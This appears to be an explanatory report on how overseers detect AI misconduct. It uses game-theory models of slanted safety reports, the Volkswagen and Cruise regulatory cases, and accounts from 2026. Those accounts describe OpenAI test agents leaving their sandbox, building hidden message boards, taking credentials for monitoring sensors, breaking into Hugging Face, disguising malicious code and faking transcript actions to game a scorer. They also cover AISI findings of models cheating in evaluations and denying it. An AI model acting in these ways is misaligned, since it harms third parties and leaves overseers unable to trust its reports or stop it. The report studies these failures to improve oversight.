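Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation, in which the human overestimates the result, and overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real value to make a good impression. They prove that if training on a partial view favours a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy shows at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

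A developer who knew exactly what the human saw and believed could correct for some of this. In four simulated tests, a method given that information found the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that test was not enough for any method to identify the best policy.

A system trained in this way can therefore learn to hide bad news without having any goal of staying in operation.

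### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice from a sender who has a stake in the receiver's decision and knows something the receiver does not. Economists call such advice *cheap talk*, because the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot verify it. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies.

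Suppose, as in a standard case of their model, that the right power setting for a machine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The overseer wants to use exactly that setting, the system does best at a setting 10 points higher, and each one's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred setting. The overseer cannot trust an exact figure, because the system would gain by exaggerating it. The system can credibly tell her only whether the right setting is above or below 30. She then chooses the middle of the range it reports, which is 65 or 15. If the right setting is exactly 30, the system would like 40, which is equally far from both choices. It therefore prefers 65 when the right setting is above 30 and 15 when it is below, so it has no reason to lie. If the system's preferred setting were 25 or more points too high, it could not credibly tell her anything.

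According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but it conveys no information when one's gain is always the other's loss. Reports from a system that gains by running whether or not it is safe can be uninformative for a similar reason. If one message would persuade the overseer to let the system run and another would not, the system would always send the first. That message would be equally likely whether or not the system was safe, so its likelihood ratio would be 1, like that of the light at Three Mile Island.

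In the laboratory games described in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders revealed more of the truth than this theory predicts, and receivers relied more on what they were told. An overseer who does the same as those receivers may trust an AI system too much, since current models sometimes misreport their own work.

### Choosing what the overseer learns

A sender can do better by choosing in advance how to gather and report information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full result.

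Out of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation gives the result "guilty" for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with this result has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

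An AI company that chooses its own safety tests is in a similar position, even if it must publish every result. It can choose tests that safe systems always pass and that some unsafe systems pass too.

### An overseer, a slanted report and a check

The same reasoning applies to the decision to stop a system, as in this example, invented for this report. A system is unsafe with probability 0.4 and has information that shows whether it is. The overseer gains 1 from a safe run, loses 4 from an unsafe one, and gets 0 if she stops the system. She should therefore stop it when the probability that it is unsafe is above 0.2, so with no other information she always stops it. The system gains by running whether or not it is safe.

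Suppose the system can commit to a reporting policy that the overseer knows. Its best policy is to report "safe" whenever it is safe, and also 37.5% of the time when it is unsafe. Out of 1,000 such systems, 600 are safe and 400 are unsafe. All 600 safe systems and 150 of the unsafe ones report "safe", so exactly 20% of the 750 systems with this report are unsafe. The overseer lets all 750 run. She gains 600 from the safe ones and loses 600 from the unsafe ones, so her expected gain is 0, the same as if she had stopped everything.

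Now she adds an independent check that catches 80% of unsafe systems and never raises a false alarm. It catches 320 of the 400 unsafe systems, and she stops those whatever they report. Among the 680 that pass, 80 are unsafe, or about 12%. That is below her threshold, so she would let them all run even without a report. The system now does best by always saying "safe", because an admission could only lead her to stop more systems. The system's report is therefore worthless to her, and her expected gain of 0.28 comes entirely from the check.

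| What the overseer relies on | Systems that run | Unsafe runs | Her expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No report and no check | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The slanted report | 75% | 15% | 0 |
| The check, with a system that always says "safe" | 68% | 8% | 0.28 |
| A fully honest report | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |

The slanted report leaves the overseer no worse off, but it may harm other people because she now allows unsafe runs 15% of the time instead of never. If her payoffs leave out some of the harm to the public, the public would be better off if she ignored the report.

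A weaker check might not help her at all. If it caught only half of the unsafe systems, 200 of them would pass along with the 600 safe ones. The system could then falsely report "safe" in 75% of those 200 cases, up from 37.5% without the check, and 150 unsafe systems would run, the same number as before. With these numbers, the check helps her only if it catches more than 62.5% of unsafe systems.

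If the check also raised false alarms on 10% of safe systems, her expected gain would fall to 0.22. The system could then gain by sometimes persuading her to disregard an alarm, but all of her gain would still come from the check.

The overseer can get more truthful reports from the system by committing to a stricter rule. Suppose she has no check but binds herself to stop the system whenever the chance that it is unsafe is above 10%, instead of 20%. The system can then say "safe" in at most one in six unsafe cases and still be allowed to run. Unsafe runs fall from 15% to 6.7% of all cases, and her expected gain rises from 0 to 0.33. The rule must bind her, because if the chance were 15%, she would be better off letting the system run.

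### When the system cannot commit

The slanted policy requires 250 of the 400 unsafe systems to report "unsafe", although each would do better by reporting "safe". If nothing enforces the policy, every system reports "safe". The overseer knows this, so she learns nothing from the report and stops every system. Her expected gain is still 0, but the share of systems that run falls from 75% to 0%.

The result with the 80% check stays the same, because a system that always says "safe" does not need to commit to anything. The overseer still gains 0.28, and unsafe runs still happen 8% of the time. A system that cannot commit is better off with the check, because 68% of systems run with it and none run without it.

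If the overseer believed every report of "safe", she would let all 1,000 systems run, including the 400 unsafe ones, and her expected gain would be −1. The calculations so far assume that she knows how the system reports. She might estimate this from past cases where the truth became known, if the system still reports in the same way. Training can make a model's reporting habits stable to some extent, but the estimate would be misleading if the model were more honest in tests than in use.

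The result would change if the system had evidence that it could withhold but not fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. If all safe systems could prove they were safe, they would all do so, and the overseer could stop any system that didn't. She would then get the full 0.6 without needing the systems to be honest.

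### Interference with what the overseer sees

A system might also interfere with the check. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, found that even an assistant that shares the human's goal can have reasons to interfere with what the human observes. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects but left the human better informed.

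An assistant may interfere with what a user sees to pass on what it knows. In one example, a user asks for a list of available versions of a program, and the assistant hides those that will not work on her machine. It may also change the options she sees to learn what she wants from the ones she picks. Or it may do so to prevent mistakes, for example by showing her a short summary because she might misread the full manual.

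Some of these reasons disappear if the assistant and the user can communicate freely. The assistant could tell her which versions work, and she could tell it what she prefers. Emmons and colleagues warn that communication takes time in practice and that people and machines may misunderstand each other. In their simulations, an assistant had more reason to interfere when it had more information that the human lacked. An overseer may not see everything even when the system shares her goal, so a gap in what she sees does not prove that the system is working against her.

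A system that gains by running has a simpler reason to interfere. In the example with the 80% check, suppose it could secretly make the check pass every system. The overseer would let all 1,000 systems run, and her expected gain would fall from 0.28 to −1. If she knew about the tampering, she would ignore the check and stop them all. If she only suspected it, a pass would still justify letting a system run as long as she put the chance of tampering below about 22%.

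## Volkswagen and Cruise: regulators who learned the truth from someone else

Volkswagen interfered with a check in a similar way. Starting with the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that made them pass emissions tests, so regulators approved them. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a street in California. Cruise kept its state permits for three weeks afterward, and the agency that issued them did not know about the dragging at first. In both cases the regulator had the power to withdraw approval but learned about the software or the dragging from outside the company.

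### What Volkswagen showed the regulators

A carmaker cannot sell a model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and California's Air Resources Board issues its own. According to the Justice Department's *Second Superseding Indictment* of six Volkswagen managers, an application had to include results from the Federal Test Procedure, in which a car follows a published sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. It also had to describe and justify every device that could change how the emissions controls worked. A device that weakened the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage, was a *defeat device*, and the EPA would not certify a car that had one.

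Volkswagen supplied all of this itself. It also signed a statement that, to the best of its information and belief, its emissions controls would not endanger public health beyond what the standards allowed. Both agencies issued certificates based on what the company told them.

Further checks followed once a model went on sale. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for Congress, that carmakers had to retest cars already in use and that the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year at its own laboratory in Michigan. Neither programme found a problem with the Volkswagens.

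EPA staff took their own readings in the agency's laboratory, but the car's software could still determine the result. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), the software recognised the published test sequence and switched the car into a mode that met the limit on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that help form smog. On the road it cut the controls back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the limit. A car with this software was therefore about as likely to pass in the laboratory as a clean one, so a pass had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Repeating the same test in another laboratory would have added almost no information, because the software would have recognised it there too. Some language models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

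Volkswagen's engineers had concluded that they could not build a diesel engine that both met the new American emissions limit and attracted enough buyers. According to the indictment, the software in the larger 3.0-litre engines reduced the use of the urea solution that cleans the exhaust. This allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer gaps between services.

### The West Virginia road tests

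The people whose measurements contradicted the laboratory results were not looking for fraud. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out how diesels sold in the United States performed. The award was small, about $69,387 against a proposed budget of about $193,662, according to a talk about the project by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

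For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three diesel vehicles, which they called A, B and C. They fitted each with a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses the exhaust as the car drives. The five test routes covered a highway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and city driving in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Air Resources Board also let them run two of the vehicles through the standard test at its laboratory in El Monte, California.

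The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Vehicle | In California's laboratory | On the five road routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (Volkswagen Jetta) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen Passat) | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (BMW) | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

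Several innocent explanations were already unlikely. Thompson and colleagues had scanned the vehicles for fault codes and found none. They had also compared their portable instruments with the laboratory's. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the road results look better, because engines usually pollute more when they start cold. And as Yacobucci points out, the BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

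The road tests did not reveal the cause of the excess emissions. Vehicle A emitted 19% to 90% more nitrogen oxides while it was burning soot out of its particle filter, and the engineers had a plausible mechanical reason for this. That effect is far too small to explain a fifteenfold excess, but an engineer looking for a mechanical explanation could have started there. Thompson and colleagues also warned that results from three vehicles might not apply to others.

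A less varied road test might have missed the problem. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, vehicle B's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they stayed below it on flat stretches with cruise control set to 120 km/h.

The West Virginia team later said in a slide presentation, CAFEE (2019), that serendipity had played a major role. This seems fair, since no regulator had ordered the test that exposed this defeat device, even though the EPA had been catching makers with such devices since the 1970s and had accused Volkswagen itself of using one in 1973.

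### Eighteen months of explanations

The engineers made their results public in the spring of 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating on 3 September 2015. In between, the Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, asked the company increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen answered with test results, data and presentations that pointed to ordinary technical faults. The Justice Department says this continued for over eighteen months and obstructed the regulators' search for the truth.

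Volkswagen first told the agencies that a software fault was to blame and that a voluntary recall would fix it. According to the EPA's 18 September 2015 notice of violation, the Air Resources Board then tested recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the recall had helped only slightly. The Board widened its tests to look for the cause, but none of the faults Volkswagen had suggested could explain the readings.

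Meanwhile, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some cars were breaking down because they stayed in the cleaner test mode on the road, which put stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly from the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars through software updates, which it told regulators would improve durability and emissions.

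The EPA wrote in its notice that Volkswagen admitted to a defeat device only after it became clear that neither agency would approve the 2016 diesels until the company explained the readings. The agencies could withhold approval without knowing about the software, because Volkswagen could not explain a large discrepancy and the law put the burden on the applicant. Volkswagen had been able to keep selling cars while it offered one explanation after another, but now it would lose sales for each further month without a good one.

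According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen told the agencies that three generations of its 2.0-litre engines had a second set of controls intended to run only during certification tests. The EPA then refused to certify the 2016 diesels, which stopped their sale.

Once the regulators changed their tests, they got results quickly. On 25 September 2015 the EPA (2015) wrote to manufacturers that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet, citing a regulation that already allowed this. The California Air Resources Board sent a similar warning the same day. By 2 November, 38 days later, the board's *Defeat Device Screening Volkswagen Group of America, Inc. (VW)* (2015) had told the company that an Audi and a Volkswagen with 3.0-litre engines had shown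 the same behaviour on non-standard cycles. Tests by the EPA and Environment Canada supported this. Cars with the larger engine had been on sale since the 2009 model year. The regulators knew by then what to look for, so the 38 days do not show how long they would have needed in 2009, but they already had the legal power to look.

Regulators refused to certify new cars, but most of the roughly 590,000 cars involved were already on the road. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the excess pollution caused 59 deaths and cost $450 million (cited in slides from the International Council on Clean Transportation, ICCT 2016). In January 2016 California rejected Volkswagen's first plan for recalling the 2.0-litre cars. A year later the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5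 billion in civil penalties. It also agreed to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had detected the excess pollution.

### What Cruise showed the regulator

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman at the corner of Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

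Cruise later explained in a recall notice that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, to which it was programmed to respond by pulling over. The car's cameras had nonetheless recorded the event.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed Cruise to run driverless cars, met the company the next day. According to the department's suspension order, Cruise showed it video from the car's cameras that ended at the first stop, and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The video therefore left out the part in which the car, not a human driver, was responsible for what happened to the woman. The department says it learned of the second movement from another government agency, which the order does not name. It asked Cruise for the additional footage and received it on 13 October.

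On 24 October the department immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, because it found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The order says that the omission had made it harder for the department to judge the cars in time. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless service across the country.

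Cruise disputed the department's account, saying it had shared information with regulators soon after the crash, including the full video. It then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Employees had tried to play the full video in those briefings, but poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise told the officials what the end of the video showed, because the company meant to rely on the video itself to inform them. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive the officials.

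Cruise was paying for that investigation, and federal prosecutors later reached a harsher result on a related matter. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The report, sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, left out the dragging. Cruise had already agreed in September to pay that agency $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. In June the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, had approved a $112,500 penalty. None of these cases settles what appeared on the screen in the meeting with the Department of Motor Vehicles.

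### A new measurement and an existing record

The Department of Motor Vehicles could have avoided that dispute by asking for a copy of the full recording, which existed within minutes of the crash. The department could then have watched it without depending on Cruise's internet connection or on anyone's willingness to explain it.

Volkswagen's laboratory results were real and the cars had passed, so a complete copy of the results would not have helped the EPA in the same way. Someone had to drive the cars on ordinary roads and measure the exhaust. The nearest thing to an existing record of the fraud was the software in every car. An inspector with access to the code might have found the switch, but it would have been hard to recognise. According to the indictment, the people behind it called it, among other things, the "acoustic function".

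A regulator that needs a new measurement has to choose conditions that the maker cannot predict or recognise. When the evidence already exists, the regulator has to know what to ask for. The Department of Motor Vehicles asked for the rest of the video only after another agency told it that the car had moved again. A standing rule requiring companies to hand over the full recording after any crash with an injury would have made that tip unnecessary.

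Even a full copy of the recording would have come from Cruise, whose cameras made it and whose computers stored it. On the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for audits, logs that the provider controls rank only one step above the system's own narrative. The department would have had stronger evidence if it could also have checked the recording against witnesses' accounts or the position of the car.

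The delay was far longer in the Volkswagen case. The first cheating cars were from the 2009 model year, so more than five years passed before the West Virginia engineers published their results, and about another eighteen months before Volkswagen admitted the cheating. In the Cruise case, the department received the full video ten days after its first meeting with the company and suspended the permits eleven days later. If it had received the video at that meeting and taken the same eleven days to decide, it would have suspended the permits on 14 October.

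## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in 2026: who noticed, and when

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the environment they were supposed to stay in and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had the agents' logs and could switch the agents off. Hugging Face had neither the logs nor that control, but it detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and told the public on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that the agents were its own until 20 July, whereas Volkswagen and Cruise had known things about their cars that their regulators did not.

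OpenAI both made and oversaw the agents. The channels that mattered were those through which news about the agents could reach staff with the power to stop them.

### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, traces the behaviour back to the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking for it on a server that supplied software to OpenAI's agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

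The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who summarise the brief, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

On 26 June, agents in a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software, gained administrator control of a server on the research network. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning of the network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents went on using the server until 4 July.

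The on-call staff therefore considered a stop and knew a good deal about what the agents were doing. The alert may have seemed unremarkable because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so well-behaved runs may set off similar alarms. The drain pipe at Three Mile Island always ran hot, so its temperature was similarly weak evidence of a fault. The message board was better evidence, since agents that were meant to be isolated had no legitimate use for one. Stopping would also have had little downside, so even a modest chance of a serious fault could have justified it. Ending that run would not have prevented the intrusion, which later runs carried out, but it might have led staff to look harder before those runs began.

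OpenAI discovered how far the agents had got because their heavy traffic made the server fail late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the next day found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a rebuilt server, which wiped the messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board.

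OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the first board, or its significance, when they dealt with the outage. The staff who handled the alert on 27 June had identified the board, but that information did not reach those leaders, much as the warnings about the relief valve at Davis-Besse never reached other plants.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

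### What each company knew

Hugging Face saw the intrusion on its own systems, where the harm was taking place. *The Law of Stop* notes that the company stopped the activity without knowing where it came from.

The attack had already weakened by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks an external process probably stopped them, but could not establish why.

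On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion with its own agents.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests was about its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the software server. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. OpenAI reports no interference with the tool's alerts, but an overseer can no longer treat a source of information as independent once the AI system has credentials for it.

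On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored their files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

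Until then, Hugging Face knew only that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI knew only that its agents had broken into one of its own servers. OpenAI was better placed to connect the two incidents because it held the agents' records. It could have searched them on 17 July for references to Hugging Face, before the agents took over more of its systems on 19 July.

Those records included the agents' chain of thought, in which they often openly discussed what they were doing. OpenAI already used automated monitoring to read such text, but mainly for its internal coding agents rather than for research runs. Knowing afterward what to look for, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

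METR searched the transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, and found no agent that tried to tell a human about the misconduct. Only three to six considered it. Some decided that it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

### Victims as a channel

A victim's evidence has an advantage because the developer does not produce it and would find it hard to suppress. Hugging Face could have published its findings even if OpenAI had objected.

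The agents had more influence over that evidence than OpenAI did. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, and METR found that one of them wrote an innocent-looking description for a malicious change to the company's code.

A victim also has to notice that something is wrong. Hugging Face had a security team, which many organisations lack, and the agents' activity was extensive. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI run had already used other people's account credentials to create a project on Hugging Face's site. Activity of that kind may be much harder for a company to distinguish from a customer's ordinary use. Even an alert victim usually learns of an attack only after it has done some harm.

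### Stopping after the discovery

OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. By 23 July staff had reported that every run using the family of research models involved had been shut down, but they found and shut down another version on 29 July. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the intrusion's main model, which it had built for internal research.

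OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious warning about it is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. Volkswagen likewise had to explain its readings before regulators would approve the 2016 diesels. OpenAI says it is also clarifying who has the right to pause or end a run, and building tools that end tests automatically if nobody responds.

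### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public notice to say that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, would assess how the models had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

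They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. At first OpenAI gave them about 80 selected transcripts and part of the message board. It added about 200 transcripts during the first visit and the board's full contents late on the last day.

The investigators then used the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in the set. They estimate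 that the final 1,300 or so transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

An auditor who had accepted the first batch would have missed most of the attack without knowing it. The test worked because two sets of records described the same events, although both came from OpenAI. Before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had also gained control of the systems that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way but could not rule it out.

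OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the May activity, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. So METR did not examine why OpenAI was slow to notice, and most of the timeline inside the company comes from OpenAI alone. Hugging Face's account independently supports the dates when it cut off access and disclosed the intrusion.

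OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The investigators stand by their findings, but admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgments in drafting and negotiating the text. Their admission is a reason for caution about any investigation that a company can decline to repeat. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

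### What the agents wanted

The first public account described a single system that strayed while trying to complete a test. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

METR's view of the agents' motives also differs from the early one. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. These agents had found another way to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

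The evidence is less clear-cut than this conclusion. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer, but also 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's report, published on the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find the solutions.

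If the agents only wanted answers, OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping answers out of reach. If they wanted to make cheating look legitimate, OpenAI also has to ask whether it can trust their records.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained actions or results that the agents had faked. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

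METR also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model's analysis often adopted the agents' point of view, and in one case it failed to make clear that the disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model was lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any lies. A tendency to excuse such conduct could have affected both the attack and the analysis of it.

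### Searching old transcripts

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its past evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Incidents this rare are hard to find. If each of the four had left its evidence in a single transcript, a search that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless transcripts would produce about 141 false alarms alongside them. Someone would then have to read every flagged transcript closely enough to tell the real incidents from the false alarms. The later discovery of a fourth incident shows that the first count was too low.

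Developers can find incidents that no victim has reported by searching old logs, but they decide whether to search, what to look for and whether to publish the result. After another company's agents caused a public incident, Anthropic searched the transcripts it already had. If a rule required regular searches, developers would not need such an incident to prompt them, but an outsider would still have to check that the searches were thorough.

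The delays in the OpenAI case were as follows:

| What happened | When | Who noticed first | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages | 12 May | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May | About two weeks to notice, and until July to understand |
| Agents took control of OpenAI's software server | 26 June | OpenAI staff, on 5 July, after an outage | 9 days |
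| Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Up to 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the company under attack, had the shortest delay. OpenAI had more time to act than the 9 days shown in the third row, because it had received warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It had seen its agents on the internet more than six weeks before the intrusion, and its on-call staff had discussed stopping a run two weeks before.

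The UN panel concluded that the end of this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. How OpenAI learned of the incident supports that view. Staff found the compromised server on 5 July because the agents had overloaded it, and they stopped the tests on 19 July because a security tool flagged the agents' activity as unusual. Less conspicuous agents might not have caused the outage or the alert.

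## Using models to check models

AI companies have more transcripts than people can read, as METR did after the July intrusion. Carlucci and colleagues assume, based on what the companies have published, that automated systems flag, filter and summarise suspicious activity, and that people examine only a minority of cases in depth. At Anthropic, people review about thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026).

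An overseer learns much of what she knows about a model from the model itself or from other models. She can ask the model what it did, read its chain of thought, measure its internal activity, or have another model monitor it.

### Asking the model what it did

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied how far to trust a model's answers about its own conduct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers hacking exercises in which a model had to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. The rules limited which systems the model could attack, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted it as cheating when a model broke the rules or left the permitted area to take a shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test.

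All five models in the study tried to cheat some of the time. They came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more or less often. In one exercise, which a setup error by AISI had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, setting off a security alert.

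When AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since models that admitted an action often said it was allowed. AISI concluded that asking models is not a reliable way to detect cheating.

An admission can still be useful. Suppose a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs, admits it in half of those, and never confesses to cheating it did not do. Each of the 100 admissions then proves that the model cheated in that run. The other 900 answers are denials, and 100 of them are false, so a denial lowers the chance that the model cheated only from 20% to about 11%. If the model gains by continuing to run and denies everything, the overseer learns nothing from a denial.

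Asking a model what it did takes little effort, so an overseer may as well do it. She will probably learn more from "Which systems did you connect to?" than from "Did you cheat?", because the answer does not depend on how the model interprets the rules, and she can compare it with network records. Those records then give her independent grounds for deciding whether to stop the system.

### Reading the chain of thought

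A model's reasoning text can show how it understood a task, which actions it considered and why it chose one. OpenAI's agents openly discussed the July intrusion in their reasoning text. OpenAI defines a model's *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict properties of its behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

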